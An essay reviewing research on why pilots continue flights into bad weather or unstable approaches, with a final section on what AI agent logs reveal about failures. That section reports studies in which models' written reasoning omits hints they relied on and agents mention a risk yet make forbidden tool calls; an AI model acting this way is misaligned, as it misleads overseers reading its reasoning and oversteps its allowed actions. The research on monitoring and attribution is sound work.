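The journal article *Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument Meteorological Conditions* (Goh and Wiegmann, 2001) describes an experiment with 32 pilots from the University of Illinois's training programme, none of them qualified to fly on instruments. Most were about 20, and they had between 30 and 259 hours of visual flying. After 15 minutes of practice, each pilot flew a simulated Cessna alone on a trip of about 85 nautical miles. For the first 45 minutes, the visibility was 5 miles and the cloud base 5,000 feet. The weather then fell below the minimum for visual flight, to 2 miles and 1,500 feet, and the pilot had five minutes to flip a switch to divert. At the end, the researchers blanked the screen and asked the pilot to estimate the weather.

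Twenty-two pilots continued and ten diverted. Wiegmann and Goh compared this with an even split and concluded that pilots were more likely to continue than to divert. But an even split isn't a standard of good judgement, because if the weather called for a diversion, all 32 should have diverted. The sample is also too small to give a precise rate, so the share of similar pilots who would continue could plausibly be from about 51 to 82 per cent.

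The comparison between the two groups is more useful:

| Average for each group | Continued (22 pilots) | Diverted (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated visibility | 1.4 miles too high | none |
| Error in estimated cloud base | 2,270 feet too high | 2,213 feet too high |
| Own skill and judgement (7-point scale, 4 = average) | 4.64 | 4.25 |
| Estimated chance that weather is the cause of an accident | 34% | 50% |

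The visibility was 2 miles, but the pilots who continued estimated it at about 3.4 on average. US rules generally require 3 miles for visual flight in controlled airspace, so a typical pilot in this group may have thought the flight was still legal. Wiegmann and Goh suggest that these pilots might have diverted if they had judged the visibility correctly. On that account, they applied the right rule to a wrong estimate and need not have had any preference for continuing.

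The two groups overlapped a good deal, with individual errors varying by about a mile either side of each group's average. If the estimates followed a bell curve, perhaps a quarter to a third of the pilots who continued thought the visibility was below 3 miles. This rough calculation suggests that misreading the visibility can't account for all 22 decisions.

Misreading the cloud base can't explain why some pilots continued and others diverted, because both groups thought it was more than twice as high as it was. Nearly everyone also underestimated how long they had been flying, and again the groups did not differ significantly. A person can therefore be wrong about much of the situation and still make the choice the experimenters wanted.

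The pilots also gave their visibility estimates after choosing, which weakens the evidence further. A pilot who has just decided to carry on has a reason to remember the view as better than it was, so the decision may have produced some of the optimism. Confidence could also explain why some pilots continued. Those who did rated their own skill more highly than those who diverted, though their experience was similar. They also thought pilot error was about half as likely to cause an accident of their own as to cause accidents in general (21 per cent against 39), whereas the pilots who diverted rated the two almost the same.

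Wiegmann and Goh combined the visibility estimates with self-rated skill and self-rated frequency of risk-taking in a formula that classified 87 per cent of the pilots correctly. The visibility estimates carried the most weight. Guessing that every pilot continued would have been right for 69 per cent. However, they had chosen the candidate factors because earlier analyses of the same pilots suggested that these separated those who continued from those who did not, and a formula built this way usually does less well on new people.

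The experiment supports the idea that pilots who continue often think the weather is better than it is, but it doesn't show that having a plan causes this error. All 32 pilots had already flown for 45 minutes, so the researchers couldn't compare them with pilots who had flown less.

### Bad weather early or late in the flight

*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002) came closer to testing the effect of history. In another simulated cross-country flight, some pilots met instrument conditions early and others met them later. The researchers recorded how long and how far each pilot flew into the weather before diverting. If people continue because they don't want to waste the time and effort already spent, the pilots who met the weather later should have flown further into it.

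Instead, pilots who met the weather early flew into it for longer before diverting and gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Less experienced pilots also flew further into it. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that misjudging the situation and inexperience explained at least part of the behaviour better than a growing willingness to take risks as a flight goes on.

Saxton's (2008) master's thesis, *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time*, gives two explanations for this result. The first is that pilots who meet bad weather soon after take-off have recently read a forecast of better weather, so they fly on while they look around to resolve the contradiction. Later in a flight, pilots can assume that the forecast is out of date and trust what they see. The second is that pilots notice a change by comparing it with the steady weather before it, so those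 who have had only a few minutes of steady weather are slower to notice that conditions are getting worse.

Neither explanation requires attachment to the plan. The forecast is part of the pilot's history, but it affects the decision as evidence, so a newcomer who had read the same forecast should also be slow to abandon it. The result may also have a practical explanation. A pilot who has just set off may have a familiar airport close behind, which may make it less risky to look a little further ahead before turning back.

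The 2002 result is evidence against the idea that commitment to a plan grows with the time invested, and against the NASA group's suggestion that the bias strengthens near the end of a task. It is also a reason for caution about the Dallas radar study, in which crews became far more willing to fly through storms when close to the runway. If nearness to the goal doesn't have that effect in a simulator, the other things that change near an airport become more plausible causes. But every pilot in the 2002 experiment had a plan from take-off, so the experiment can't rule out a constant reluctance to change plans.

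Saxton's own experiment gave weaker support to the same pattern. She asked 40 instrument-rated pilots to make a simulated flight of about 42 minutes under visual rules, carrying a liver from Daytona Beach to a patient in Gainesville. A staged radio failure kept them from asking to switch to an instrument flight plan. The weather began to worsen after 12 minutes for half of them and after 30 minutes for the rest. Saxton counted the minutes they then kept flying before diverting, up to 15.

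Overall, the early and late groups did not differ significantly. Among pilots with no bonus for arriving, those who met the weather early flew on for an average of 7.6 minutes and those who met it late for 8.6. The 2002 pattern appeared only among pilots offered a bonus, who flew on for an average of 12.8 minutes if they met the weather early and 7.0 if they met it late. That comparison may be uneven, because the late group had less time to continue. On the planned timings, a pilot in that group would reach Gainesville about 12 minutes after the weather began to worsen.

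The thesis also shows the difficulty of judging pilots by a standard the experimenter sets. Saxton says the weather eventually became instrument conditions, but she never set visibility below 3 miles, and she acknowledges that the weather looked better on the screen than the settings implied. Some of the pilots who continued may have been right that they could still fly visually.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, one into deteriorating weather along a coast and one over mountains with cloud building beneath the aircraft. They broke the visual flight rules in 42 per cent of the flights. In the coastal scenario, pilots who had flown further were more likely to continue. Those who continued also perceived the risks differently, tolerated more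 risk, and tended to be more active and better qualified than the others.

In the 2024 experiment, having flown further made pilots more likely to continue, and the bolder pilots were the better qualified ones, which reverses two of the 2002 findings. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Wiegmann and colleagues measured how far pilots went before diverting, whereas the 2024 experiment recorded whether they continued. Flying low along a coast also gives a pilot different options from a cross-country flight. The 2002 result is still good evidence that investment doesn't always make people persist, but it no longer supports the broader claim that investment makes no difference.

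### Changes that pilots miss

A pilot can misread the weather by misjudging what is outside the window, or by not noticing that a report or a symbol has changed. Ahlstrom, Racine and colleagues (2019) studied both in simulations for the US Federal Aviation Administration, in *General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making*. In the first simulation, 93 private pilots flew from Allentown, Pennsylvania, towards Martinsburg, West Virginia. A tablet display in the cockpit marked airports in one colour for visual conditions and another for instrument conditions. Ten minutes into the flight, the symbol for the destination changed to instrument conditions, and the symbols for other airports changed later.

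The researchers had redesigned the symbols to make such changes stand out, but pilots still detected only 52 per cent of the changes with one design and 62 per cent with the other. Ahlstrom and colleagues note that detection was better than in earlier research, but that more conspicuous symbols could not guarantee that pilots would notice a change.

These failures show how a pilot's history with a flight could matter even if the pilot isn't reluctant to give up the plan. A pilot who looked at the display before it changed believes the destination is clear and has to look again to learn otherwise. A newcomer who first looks at the same display after the change sees the current symbol, and so is more likely to have the right information. A researcher who didn't measure what each of them had noticed could easily mistake this difference for attachment to the plan.

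Saxton describes research by Burian, Orasanu and Hitt, who found more plan continuation when weather deteriorated slowly than when it deteriorated quickly. This fits well with pilots not noticing how much conditions have changed. The difference is hard to explain by a simple wish to arrive, which should be just as strong in either case.

Muthard and Wickens also studied pilots who missed changes that should have prompted a new plan. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, cite research in which plan continuation errors were most common among pilots who monitored their airspace inadequately. This association could arise because missing information leads pilots to continue. But a pilot who has already decided to land may also stop looking for reasons not to, so poor monitoring could also be a result of that commitment.

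Frédéric Dehais and colleagues briefly removed or altered the display on which a pilot was fixated, and found that this could change the pilot's decision even though the weather and the distance to the destination stayed the same. This suggests that pilots continue partly because of where their attention is fixed, rather than because they have made a settled judgement that the risk is worth taking.

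However, an interruption can do more than free the pilot to look elsewhere. It can also signal that something is wrong and make the pilot stop and choose, and any message that replaces the display may work as advice. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers have to compare pilots who receive the message and lose the display with pilots who receive the same message and keep the display.

Ahlstrom and colleagues' findings complicate the account from Illinois. They asked pilots to estimate visibility at set times during the flight instead of after the decision, and on average the pilots underestimated it. Ahlstrom and colleagues warn that failing to assess visibility raises the odds of flying into instrument conditions, but a pilot who underestimates visibility should, if anything, turn back too soon.

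The difference may come from the weather each team simulated. The pilots in Illinois judged a visibility of 2 miles, while those in the federal simulations judged visibilities of roughly 10 to 30 nautical miles. People may pull their estimates towards a middling value, so that they underestimate very good visibility and overestimate very poor visibility. The screens could also have made distant objects harder or easier to see. Either way, the optimism in the Illinois experiment doesn't look like a general habit of seeing the weather as better than it is.

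### Giving pilots the missing information

If misreading causes people to continue, better information should make them change their plans more often. In the second federal simulation, 95 pilots flew a route in Alaska from near Juneau to Skagway. All had a weather display, and for half of them it included a blue line as a reminder of the forecast visibility and the distance to dangerous rain. Pilots with the line were clearly more aware of the weather. Awareness is one step towards a decision, so this result alone doesn't show how many more pilots would turn round.

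Parmar and Thomas tested a display that gives the risk as a number. Their argument is that pilots may see each storm correctly and still underestimate the danger of a whole route, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of harm is *p* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

Suppose a pilot has a 1 per cent chance of coming too close to a storm in every five minutes of flight. Over 45 minutes, or nine periods, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, about 8.6 per cent. A pilot who looks only a few minutes ahead will see a series of small risks and may never consider the total. The real calculation is harder because storm cells move together, so the periods aren't independent, and nobody could do it mentally while flying. A pilot can therefore misjudge the total risk even if every estimate of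 the current weather is right.

In their experiment, novices judged routes through storms using radar images that were 15 minutes old. Some saw only the radar. Others also saw an estimate, at one of three levels of accuracy, of the probability that the route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. The least accurate version matched what forecasters could already do, and the most accurate was probably not achievable in practice. Participants relied on the probability and made better decisions with it.

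This is good evidence that people misjudge accumulated risk and that a display can help. It is weaker evidence about plan continuation, because the participants were novices evaluating routes, not pilots partway through their own flight, and so had little to be committed to. To test whether the display corrects a plan continuation bias, researchers would have to check whether it helps committed pilots more than people new to the decision. If it helps both equally, it makes a hard judgement easier in general, which doesn't show that it corrects the bias.

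Some earlier displays were less successful. Parmar and Thomas describe an experiment with a tool that marked areas pilots would probably want to avoid because of storms. Pilots underestimated the risk in these areas and flew through them even when the display gave probabilities. Parmar and Thomas designed their display to calculate the risk for a pilot's own route because they suspect that pilots find it hard to work this out from a map of probabilities. The pilots may instead have understood the map well enough and thought the risk acceptable.

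### Is a misreading a bias?

Inexperienced private pilots who continue in slowly worsening weather probably often do so because they misread it. The pilots who continued in Illinois overestimated how far they could see, and those who met bad weather early in the 2002 experiment judged it more favourably and flew further into it. The missed symbols show that even pilots with a cockpit weather display are often unaware of a change that should matter to them.

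No one has measured what share of continuations would disappear if every pilot read the situation correctly. The overlap in the Illinois estimates and the more risk-tolerant pilots in the 2024 experiment both suggest that some would remain. The share that would disappear is probably smaller in commercial flying, where simulators leave out much of what affects the decision. Harris, Fein and Machin (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, reviewed ten studies involving commercial pilots and found an influence towards continuing, a growing acceptance of risk, or both in every study. The trainees in Illinois had no employer or passengers. When asked, they gave such pressures little weight, but Wiegmann and Goh acknowledge that the questions didn't match the flight the trainees had just made.

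Experienced crews may also judge the danger correctly and continue anyway. The captain of Flight 1420 had recognized the storm, but he may have been relying on the first officer's misreading of the wind. A crew can therefore accept one danger and miss another within a minute, and a reviewer who must choose a single cause for the whole approach will get part of it wrong.

Whether "bias" is the right word depends on why the pilot misread the situation. The Illinois pilots consistently misjudged the cloud base in one direction, which is a bias in the statistical sense. But the pilots who turned back made the same error, so it was not a bias towards the plan. If a screen makes cloud look higher than it is, a better screen would correct the error.

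The name "plan continuation bias" fits better if having a plan under way makes people read the same evidence more favourably. For example, a pilot might misread the situation by dismissing a report of low visibility because it would mean turning back. The 2002 experiment tested something like this by varying how long the plan had been under way, and pilots who had been flying for less time were more optimistic. This doesn't support the idea that optimism grows with investment in the plan. Optimism could still begin when the plan does, but detecting that would require a fresh-start comparison with pilots who have no plan under way.

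A pilot who misses a change because he checked the display before it happened falls between these cases. His history with the flight affected his choice, since a newcomer looking at the same display would have noticed the change. But he may have had no preference for continuing and might have turned back at once if somebody had pointed out the change, so calling this a bias would wrongly suggest that he needed persuading.

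## Do people continue although they can see the danger?

Some pilots know that the weather is bad and fly on. Harris and colleagues describe a survey in which Wiggins and colleagues compared pilots who had entered instrument conditions deliberately with pilots who had done so by mistake. Those who had entered deliberately had met similar conditions more often, and the others reported more anxiety. The survey relies on pilots' own accounts of past events, and some may have preferred to call a mistake a choice. But if some pilots did fly into cloud on purpose, misreading the weather can't be the whole explanation.

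Pilots who recognize the danger may continue because they see turning back as a loss, want to avoid wasting the time and money already spent, respond to pay or social pressure, or find it hard to switch to another plan. Under any of these explanations, pilots who judge the danger alike could still choose differently, which would not happen if misreading the danger were the only cause.

### Seeing a diversion as a loss

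Kahneman and Tversky's work on framing suggests that people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and that each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, to simplify, that a gain or loss feels as large as its square root. A certain loss of £100 then feels like −10, while an even chance of losing £200 or nothing feels like −7.1 on average, so people would gamble. With gains, a certain £100 feels like 10 and an even chance of £200 or nothing feels like 7.1 on average, so they would take the certain gain.

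A pilot who judges outcomes against arriving on time will see a diversion as a certain loss, and may gamble on the landing. To distinguish this from misreading the weather, researchers can give all pilots the same weather information and change only how the choice is described. If pilots continue only because they misread the weather, there is no reason to expect the description to affect their decisions.

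Harris and colleagues describe a 1995 study by O'Hare and Smitheram in which 24 male pilots read a scenario involving bad weather and decided whether to continue the flight. In the version framed as a loss, they could either accept the certain loss of the time and money already invested or risk losing more. Pilots given this version were significantly more likely to continue than those given the version framed as a gain.

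The experiment was small, and the pilots were not flying when they made their choices. Eight of them were students and only three held commercial licences. None of the other nine studies in the review repeats the test. O'Hare and Smitheram's result is therefore reasonable evidence that wording can affect a pilot's choice, but weak evidence of how often it does so in flight.

The theory also doesn't clearly predict that the pilot will continue. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy insurance, accepting a certain small loss to avoid an unlikely large one. A pilot choosing between a diversion and a slight chance of a crash faces much the same choice, so the theory could predict that he will divert. It predicts that he will continue if he treats a crash as practically impossible, but that explanation depends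 partly on his estimate of the danger.

### Time and distance already spent

Pilots may also continue because turning back would waste what they have put into the flight. If so, pilots who have invested more should continue more often than others who judge the danger to be the same. In the simulator experiments described earlier, pilots who had flown further were less persistent in 2002 but more persistent in 2024.

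Neither result separates the effect of past investment from the effect of being near the destination. On a fixed route, a pilot who has flown farther also has less distance left. Researchers could separate the two by varying the length of the trip. After 80 miles, a pilot on a 100-mile flight has 20 miles left, while a pilot on a 160-mile flight has 80 left, though both have invested the same. If both continue equally often, nearness to the destination probably isn't the cause. The difference matters because a short remaining distance can be a good reason to continue, but fuel already burned can't.

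Interviews suggest another way an earlier step can lead to a later one. Paletz and colleagues interviewed 24 pilots about bad-weather flights that had challenged their skills. In three interviews, they identified what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. One pilot said his managers had asked him only to take off and have a look. Once in the air, he kept going a little further under the cloud until he was in trouble.

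At each point, the pilot only has to decide whether to go slightly further than he has already gone safely, so he may continue without any wish to recover an investment. He might refuse the whole flight if someone described it to him in advance.

### Pay and discomfort

Incentives can make pilots continue even if they aren't attached to the plan. In interviews by Bearman and colleagues, some pilots said they were paid only for flights they completed as scheduled. Others were reluctant to land in remote places where they might have to sleep in the aircraft or on the floor of a shack. In separate interviews with pilots in the Australian outback, one pilot recalled an employer saying that 400 other people wanted the job.

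If this explanation is right, changing the pay should change pilots' decisions even when the weather and their estimates of the danger stay the same. A newcomer with the same contract should respond in the same way. Losing a day's pay is part of the cost of changing the plan, so it raises the continuation threshold. An incentive can therefore produce the same behaviour as plan continuation bias even if committed pilots and newcomers do not differ.

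The evidence on whether money leads pilots to continue is mixed. In Saxton's simulated transplant flight, pilots with a bonus flew on for longer than pilots without one, but only if they met the bad weather early. Harris and colleagues also describe a study in which Pauley and colleagues asked 27 pilots how willing they were to make various flights. When the danger was weather and the attraction was income, only two pilots appeared tolerant of the risk, and those two had been involved in significantly more hazardous events than the rest. However, pilots lose no income by refusing a hypothetical flight, and the pilots in the interviews needed income to pay their rent.

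Causse and colleagues (2013) had participants perform a simplified landing task in a brain scanner. Participants made riskier decisions when they had a financial incentive than in a neutral condition. The researchers linked this to a shift in brain activity from areas of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberate reasoning towards areas associated with emotion and reward.

The scans don't show why the participants took more risks, because each of these brain areas is involved in many kinds of thinking. Taking more risks may also have been sensible within the task. If going around costs a participant money and a crash is only simulated, landing more often may be a good way to earn more, even though it would be irrational in real flying.

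### Difficulty in switching plans

A pilot might understand that the plan has failed and still find it hard to abandon. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing a response after it stops being suitable. If perseveration explains why pilots press on, those who persist should also do worse on tests of mental flexibility unrelated to flying.

*A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions in flying* (Enriquez-Geppert, Smit and colleagues, 2024) includes two studies in which Causse and colleagues gave private pilots tests of executive function and a simulated landing. The pilots had to decide whether the crosswind was within the aircraft's limit. In both studies they should have gone around because of the crosswind, but many continued the landing.

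One test was the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which people sort cards by colour, number or shape while the rule keeps changing. Someone who is slow to adapt goes on using the old rule. Another was the 2-back test, in which people watch a series of shapes and say whether each one matches the shape two steps earlier. This test measures how well they update what they hold in memory.

| | Study of 32 pilots | Study of 24 pilots |
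|---|---|---|
| Wrongly persisted with the landing | 50% | 41.6% |
| Card sorting and the landing decision | F(1,30) = 5.33, p = 0.027 | p = 0.142 |
| 2-back and the landing decision | F(1,30) = 9.76, p = 0.003 | p = 0.001 |

In the study of 32 pilots, those who persisted made more card-sorting errors. In the study of 24, card sorting did not significantly predict the decision to persist. These results don't necessarily conflict, because samples this small can easily miss a moderate effect. The analyses also differed, since the larger study compared the two groups on each test separately, while the smaller one used several tests together to predict the decision. Card sorting could therefore have been related to the decision in the smaller study without adding much to what the 2-back test already predicted.

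Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues object that even a significant result on a test like card sorting is hard to interpret, because doing well requires strategic planning, learning from feedback and updating memory as well as switching between rules. A pilot who does badly may be inflexible or may lose track.

Memory updating was the better predictor in both studies, which makes it more plausible that the pilots lost track of the wind. To judge the crosswind, a pilot has to compare the latest wind report with the aircraft's limit. If he forgets that report or keeps using an older one, he will land because he has the wrong information. The studies may therefore support misreading as an explanation at least as much as difficulty in giving up a plan. Asking each pilot for the current wind before he decided would have helped separate the two explanations.

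### How airline pilots explain continuing

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of private pilots. For the Flight Safety Foundation's project on go-arounds, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots, mostly from passenger airlines. Blajev and Curtis report that about half of them had recently both continued an unstable approach and gone around. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall one of the two events. The results for them were:

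| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| "The instability was risky or unmanageable" (6-point scale) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| "We made the right decision" (6-point scale) | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| "We should not have made that decision" (6-point scale) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Too little visual reference | 19% | 10% |
| Contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |

(The statements are paraphrases.)

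The pilots who recalled continuing had seen much less risk than those who recalled going around. Blajev and Curtis attribute this to poorer awareness of the situation, which led the pilots to play down the threat. But the continued approaches also had less wind shear, better visibility and fewer contaminated runways, so some of them probably were less dangerous. Random assignment can't remove this difference, because it only determined which event each pilot described. The pilots had already chosen whether to continue or go around, and may have gone around when conditions were worse.

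The survey's measure of awareness is also a problem, because one of its nine scales was the pilot's gut feeling of threat. A pilot who correctly judged an approach to be harmless would have felt little threat and so scored as less aware. Researchers can't check answers on these scales against the true altitude or wind, as they can when they pause a simulator and question the pilot.

*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) reports that pilots' top four reasons for continuing all concerned the crew's ability to compensate, including their experience and how well they worked together. In Blajev and Curtis's figures for the randomly assigned pilots, company pressure averaged 1.25 out of 4 among those who continued, and peer pressure 1.81. Only 4 per cent said their company reprimanded pilots for going around. Pilots may not notice or admit that pressure affected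 them, but these answers give little support to the idea that airline pilots continue mainly for fear of their employer.

In this group, 46 per cent of pilots said they had discussed a go-around before continuing. Crews who did so and then landed had considered the alternative and rejected it. Dekker suspected that what looks like a decision to continue is often just ongoing activity, and that may be true of the other pilots.

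The pilots' regret is harder to explain. They generally described their landings as normal, so a bad outcome can't be the reason. They may have judged the approach differently afterwards, which would suggest that something about being on the approach had affected their judgement. But their answers were close to the middle of the regret scale, and pilots answering a survey for a safety organization may feel they ought to regret breaking a rule.

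### Biased, or in disagreement with the rule?

Pilots who land from an unstable approach may think the limits are stricter than safety requires. In a separate part of the survey, 1,754 pilots read about a hypothetical approach and said how large a deviation would make them go around. Smith and colleagues report that at 1,000 feet, more than 80 per cent saw no need to go around for being 10 knots above the reference landing speed. At 50 feet, nearly one in five still saw no need to. The pilots were stricter about the flight path, and by 500 feet only about 10 per cent would accept a larger deviation than the industry's limit.

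These pilots had no approach under way and nothing invested in landing, like the newcomers in a fresh-start comparison, yet many of them would still have continued outside the limits. For them, at least, we don't need a bias produced by commitment to explain why they would land. But the survey had no matching group of committed pilots, so we can't tell from it whether being on a real approach would make them even more willing to continue.

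Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, tested whether the limits are stricter than they need to be. They ran three experiments for the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, with 60 pilots in simulators of large airliners. In the first two, crews began an approach at 500 or 300 feet, or at 100 feet in the first experiment only, and were often too fast, too high or off to one side. They had to land and could not choose to go around, so the researchers could see what happens when crews continue approaches they would normally abandon.

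Crews who started outside the limits at 500 or 300 feet could mostly correct the problem, and touched down in much the same place as crews who started within them. Crews who started outside the limits at 100 feet had too little time to correct it. Their deviations moved the touchdown point by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet to the side, compared with about 100 feet and 2 feet from the higher starting points. Campbell and colleagues therefore proposed that crews check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet, but have to go around only if it is still outside the limits at 300 feet.

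A pilot who is slightly too fast at 500 feet and expects to fix it may therefore be right. But the experiments don't show that this is true of every unstable approach. The largest excess speed at the start was 20 knots, while Flight 1455 was still more than 40 knots above its target speed when it touched down. The experimenter also told the crews about the aircraft's state before each run, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. Campbell and colleagues write in their discussion that wind affected touchdown in the second experiment more than anything else did, but they write in their conclusions that it had little effect compared with the state of the aircraft.

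In the first experiment, all but two of the 36 pilots were satisfied with their own airline's criteria. After the third, in which crews could choose to go around, 40 per cent were uncomfortable with a limit as low as 300 feet. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots ignore the rules because they think them too strict, unless pilots like having a strict rule and also expect to use their own judgement about it.

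Crews in the third experiment went around in 54 per cent of approaches, compared with about 3 per cent of unstable approaches in normal flying. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers deliberately disturbed most of the experimental approaches and told crews to go around if they were outside the proposed limits at 300 feet. Campbell and colleagues also point to the lack of operational pressure in a simulator, where there are no passengers with connections to catch. The crews had flown only the last part of an approach, so they had no journey to finish. The high go-around rate could therefore reflect weaker incentives to land, weaker commitment to the plan, or both, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

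The experiments do show how much pilots differ in the same situations. Pilots rated the risk of each run on a 20-point scale, and one pilot averaged 1.3 while another averaged 15.0. Because the approaches were matched, this gap must come from differences in how pilots judge risk or use the scale, whereas a low rating in the Foundation's survey could mean that the approach was safer.

Good judgement can also lead a pilot to continue. Harris and colleagues describe a simulator study by Wiggins and colleagues in which 20 pilots met deteriorating weather. Seven of the nine pilots whose test results suggested that they were good at using cues continued, compared with three of the 11 who seemed less good at it. If pilots continued only because they misread the weather, those who were better at using cues should have continued less often. They may have seen that the flight was still manageable,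 or they may have been overconfident. With so few pilots, the difference could also be much smaller in a repeat of the study.

Disagreement with the rule probably explains many continued approaches that were only slightly outside the limits, where crews expected to correct the problem and usually could. It is a poor explanation for approaches that the same pilots would have said, before the flight, they would abandon. To identify these, researchers would need to record each pilot's personal limits before the flight and then look for approaches that exceeded them.

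### One process or several?

All four influences can be described with the continuation threshold. Pilots who see a diversion as a loss give its disadvantages more weight. Past investment gives them a reason to continue that shouldn't count, whereas pay is often a legitimate reason. A pilot who has difficulty switching plans may never compare the options. But describing the influences in the same way doesn't show that they have the same cause.

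If a single tendency caused these effects, the pilots most swayed by a loss frame should also persist most after a long flight and do worst at card sorting. The experiments tested these influences on different groups of pilots, so they can't show whether the effects occur in the same people. Testing the same pilots for all of these effects would be a fairly simple way to find out.

Until someone does, several processes seem more likely than one. Some pilots enter cloud by mistake and others on purpose. Memory updating predicted persistence in both crosswind studies, which suggests a problem with keeping information up to date. Airline pilots mostly cite confidence in their crew, while some pilots flying small aircraft in remote areas cite their pay. The processes also differ in how closely they depend on the plan. A newcomer who took over the aircraft would have the same pay and airline rules,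 but no earlier investment or plan to give up. Under the definition given earlier, only the influences that would not affect the newcomer count as plan continuation bias, and the evidence for them is some of the weakest.

Two people on the same flight can also continue for different reasons. At Burbank, a better display of the aircraft's energy might have changed the captain's mind, but the first officer already knew enough to speak up.

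## What can an AI agent's log show about why it failed?

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by using software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Its log records, step by step, its inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and results. The log of a failed run can show the agent carrying on long after the task has gone wrong, which looks a lot like plan continuation.

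*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent went on as if it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the site to the repository. Until then it had seen only a blank reply, which it could have checked, but someone reading the log backwards from step 23 sees an agent pressing on in the wrong place for about 20 steps.

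Apart from what it learned in training, a language model has only its context, which is the text and sometimes images it receives at each step. If the log preserves the context, a reader can establish which cues had arrived by a given step and in what order. Accident investigators seldom know this much. The recording from Flight 1420, for example, doesn't establish which version of the wind report the captain was using. However, what the model received may differ from the original tool results, as in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), where the agent software summarises results that are too long to fit.

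Operators can also log successful runs, which gives them the counts of successes that accident files lack. They can rerun a task from a chosen step, which nobody can do with a flight.

### Stated reasons and available evidence

Even a complete log doesn't establish why a run failed, because the same record may fit several causal explanations (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be what caused the action. Researchers have tested this by giving models a hint and checking whether their reasoning mentions it. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 per cent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews more evidence of this kind and argues that the influence of written reasoning depends on how difficult the task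 is. So if an agent writes that it will keep to its approach because the work is nearly finished, that sentence may have had no effect on its next command, even though it reads like an admission of plan continuation bias.

A written plan in an agent's log is weak evidence that the agent was following it, let alone committed to it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* tested agents on diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems. With some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the agents abandoned their stated plans more than half the time. Some lost earlier steps of the plan as the context grew, and others settled on a cause before gathering enough evidence.

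Comparing what an agent wrote with what it did is also hard. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate at which actions didn't match stated decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether software guessed the decision from free text or the agent marked it with an explicit tag.

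The same caution applies to warnings. A message in an agent's context may not have influenced its choice, just as Dekker points out that data can be available without being observable. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) checks whether an agent had evidence to support an action, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the agent relied on it. When the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, some agents acted anyway. Even if the evidence had been in those agents' logs, it probably wouldn't have been the reason they acted.

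*Mind the GAP* looks for a clearer sign: the agent's reasoning mentions a risk, and the agent then makes a forbidden tool call. Such a mention resembles the captain's remark that Flight 1420 was going right into the storm. It shows that the warning at least affected what the model wrote. The software finds these cases by matching phrases, so it will miss a risk expressed in other words.

The cause may also lie outside the model, in the software that controls its tools and step limit. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines this software and notes that if agents with shorter runs succeed more often, a log study can't show whether the software stops them early, searches efficiently or allows few steps. An agent may keep going because its software gives it no way to stop, much as a crew may land because its airline discourages go-arounds.

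### Choosing the step to blame

Failure attribution means identifying which step or component caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which one or more agents worked on a question. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

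Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting that action, keeping the earlier steps unchanged, and adjusting the later ones "to ensure correctness" would make the run succeed. They attribute the failure to the earliest decisive error. Read literally, this rule nearly always picks out the first mistake, because a solvable task will succeed once every later action is correct. The labellers judged which errors were decisive by reading the logs and did not rerun the systems.

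This definition obscures an agent's persistence in an error. Suppose an agent makes a careless guess at step 3, then disregards clear messages at steps 8, 12 and 20 that the guess was wrong. Under the definition, step 3 is the cause of the failure, even if a person would think the later steps were much worse. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) explicitly instructs its model to attribute a repeated flawed strategy to the step that introduced it. Like the NTSB's rule for coding omissions, this convention partly determines what readers will find.

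The labelling guideline also requires a culprit. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the labeller must choose one anyway, and the prompt for the model that reads the whole log has the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could find the same agent and step as the experts. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log more likely to contain the error. The figures below are simple averages of the paper's results for two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

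| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

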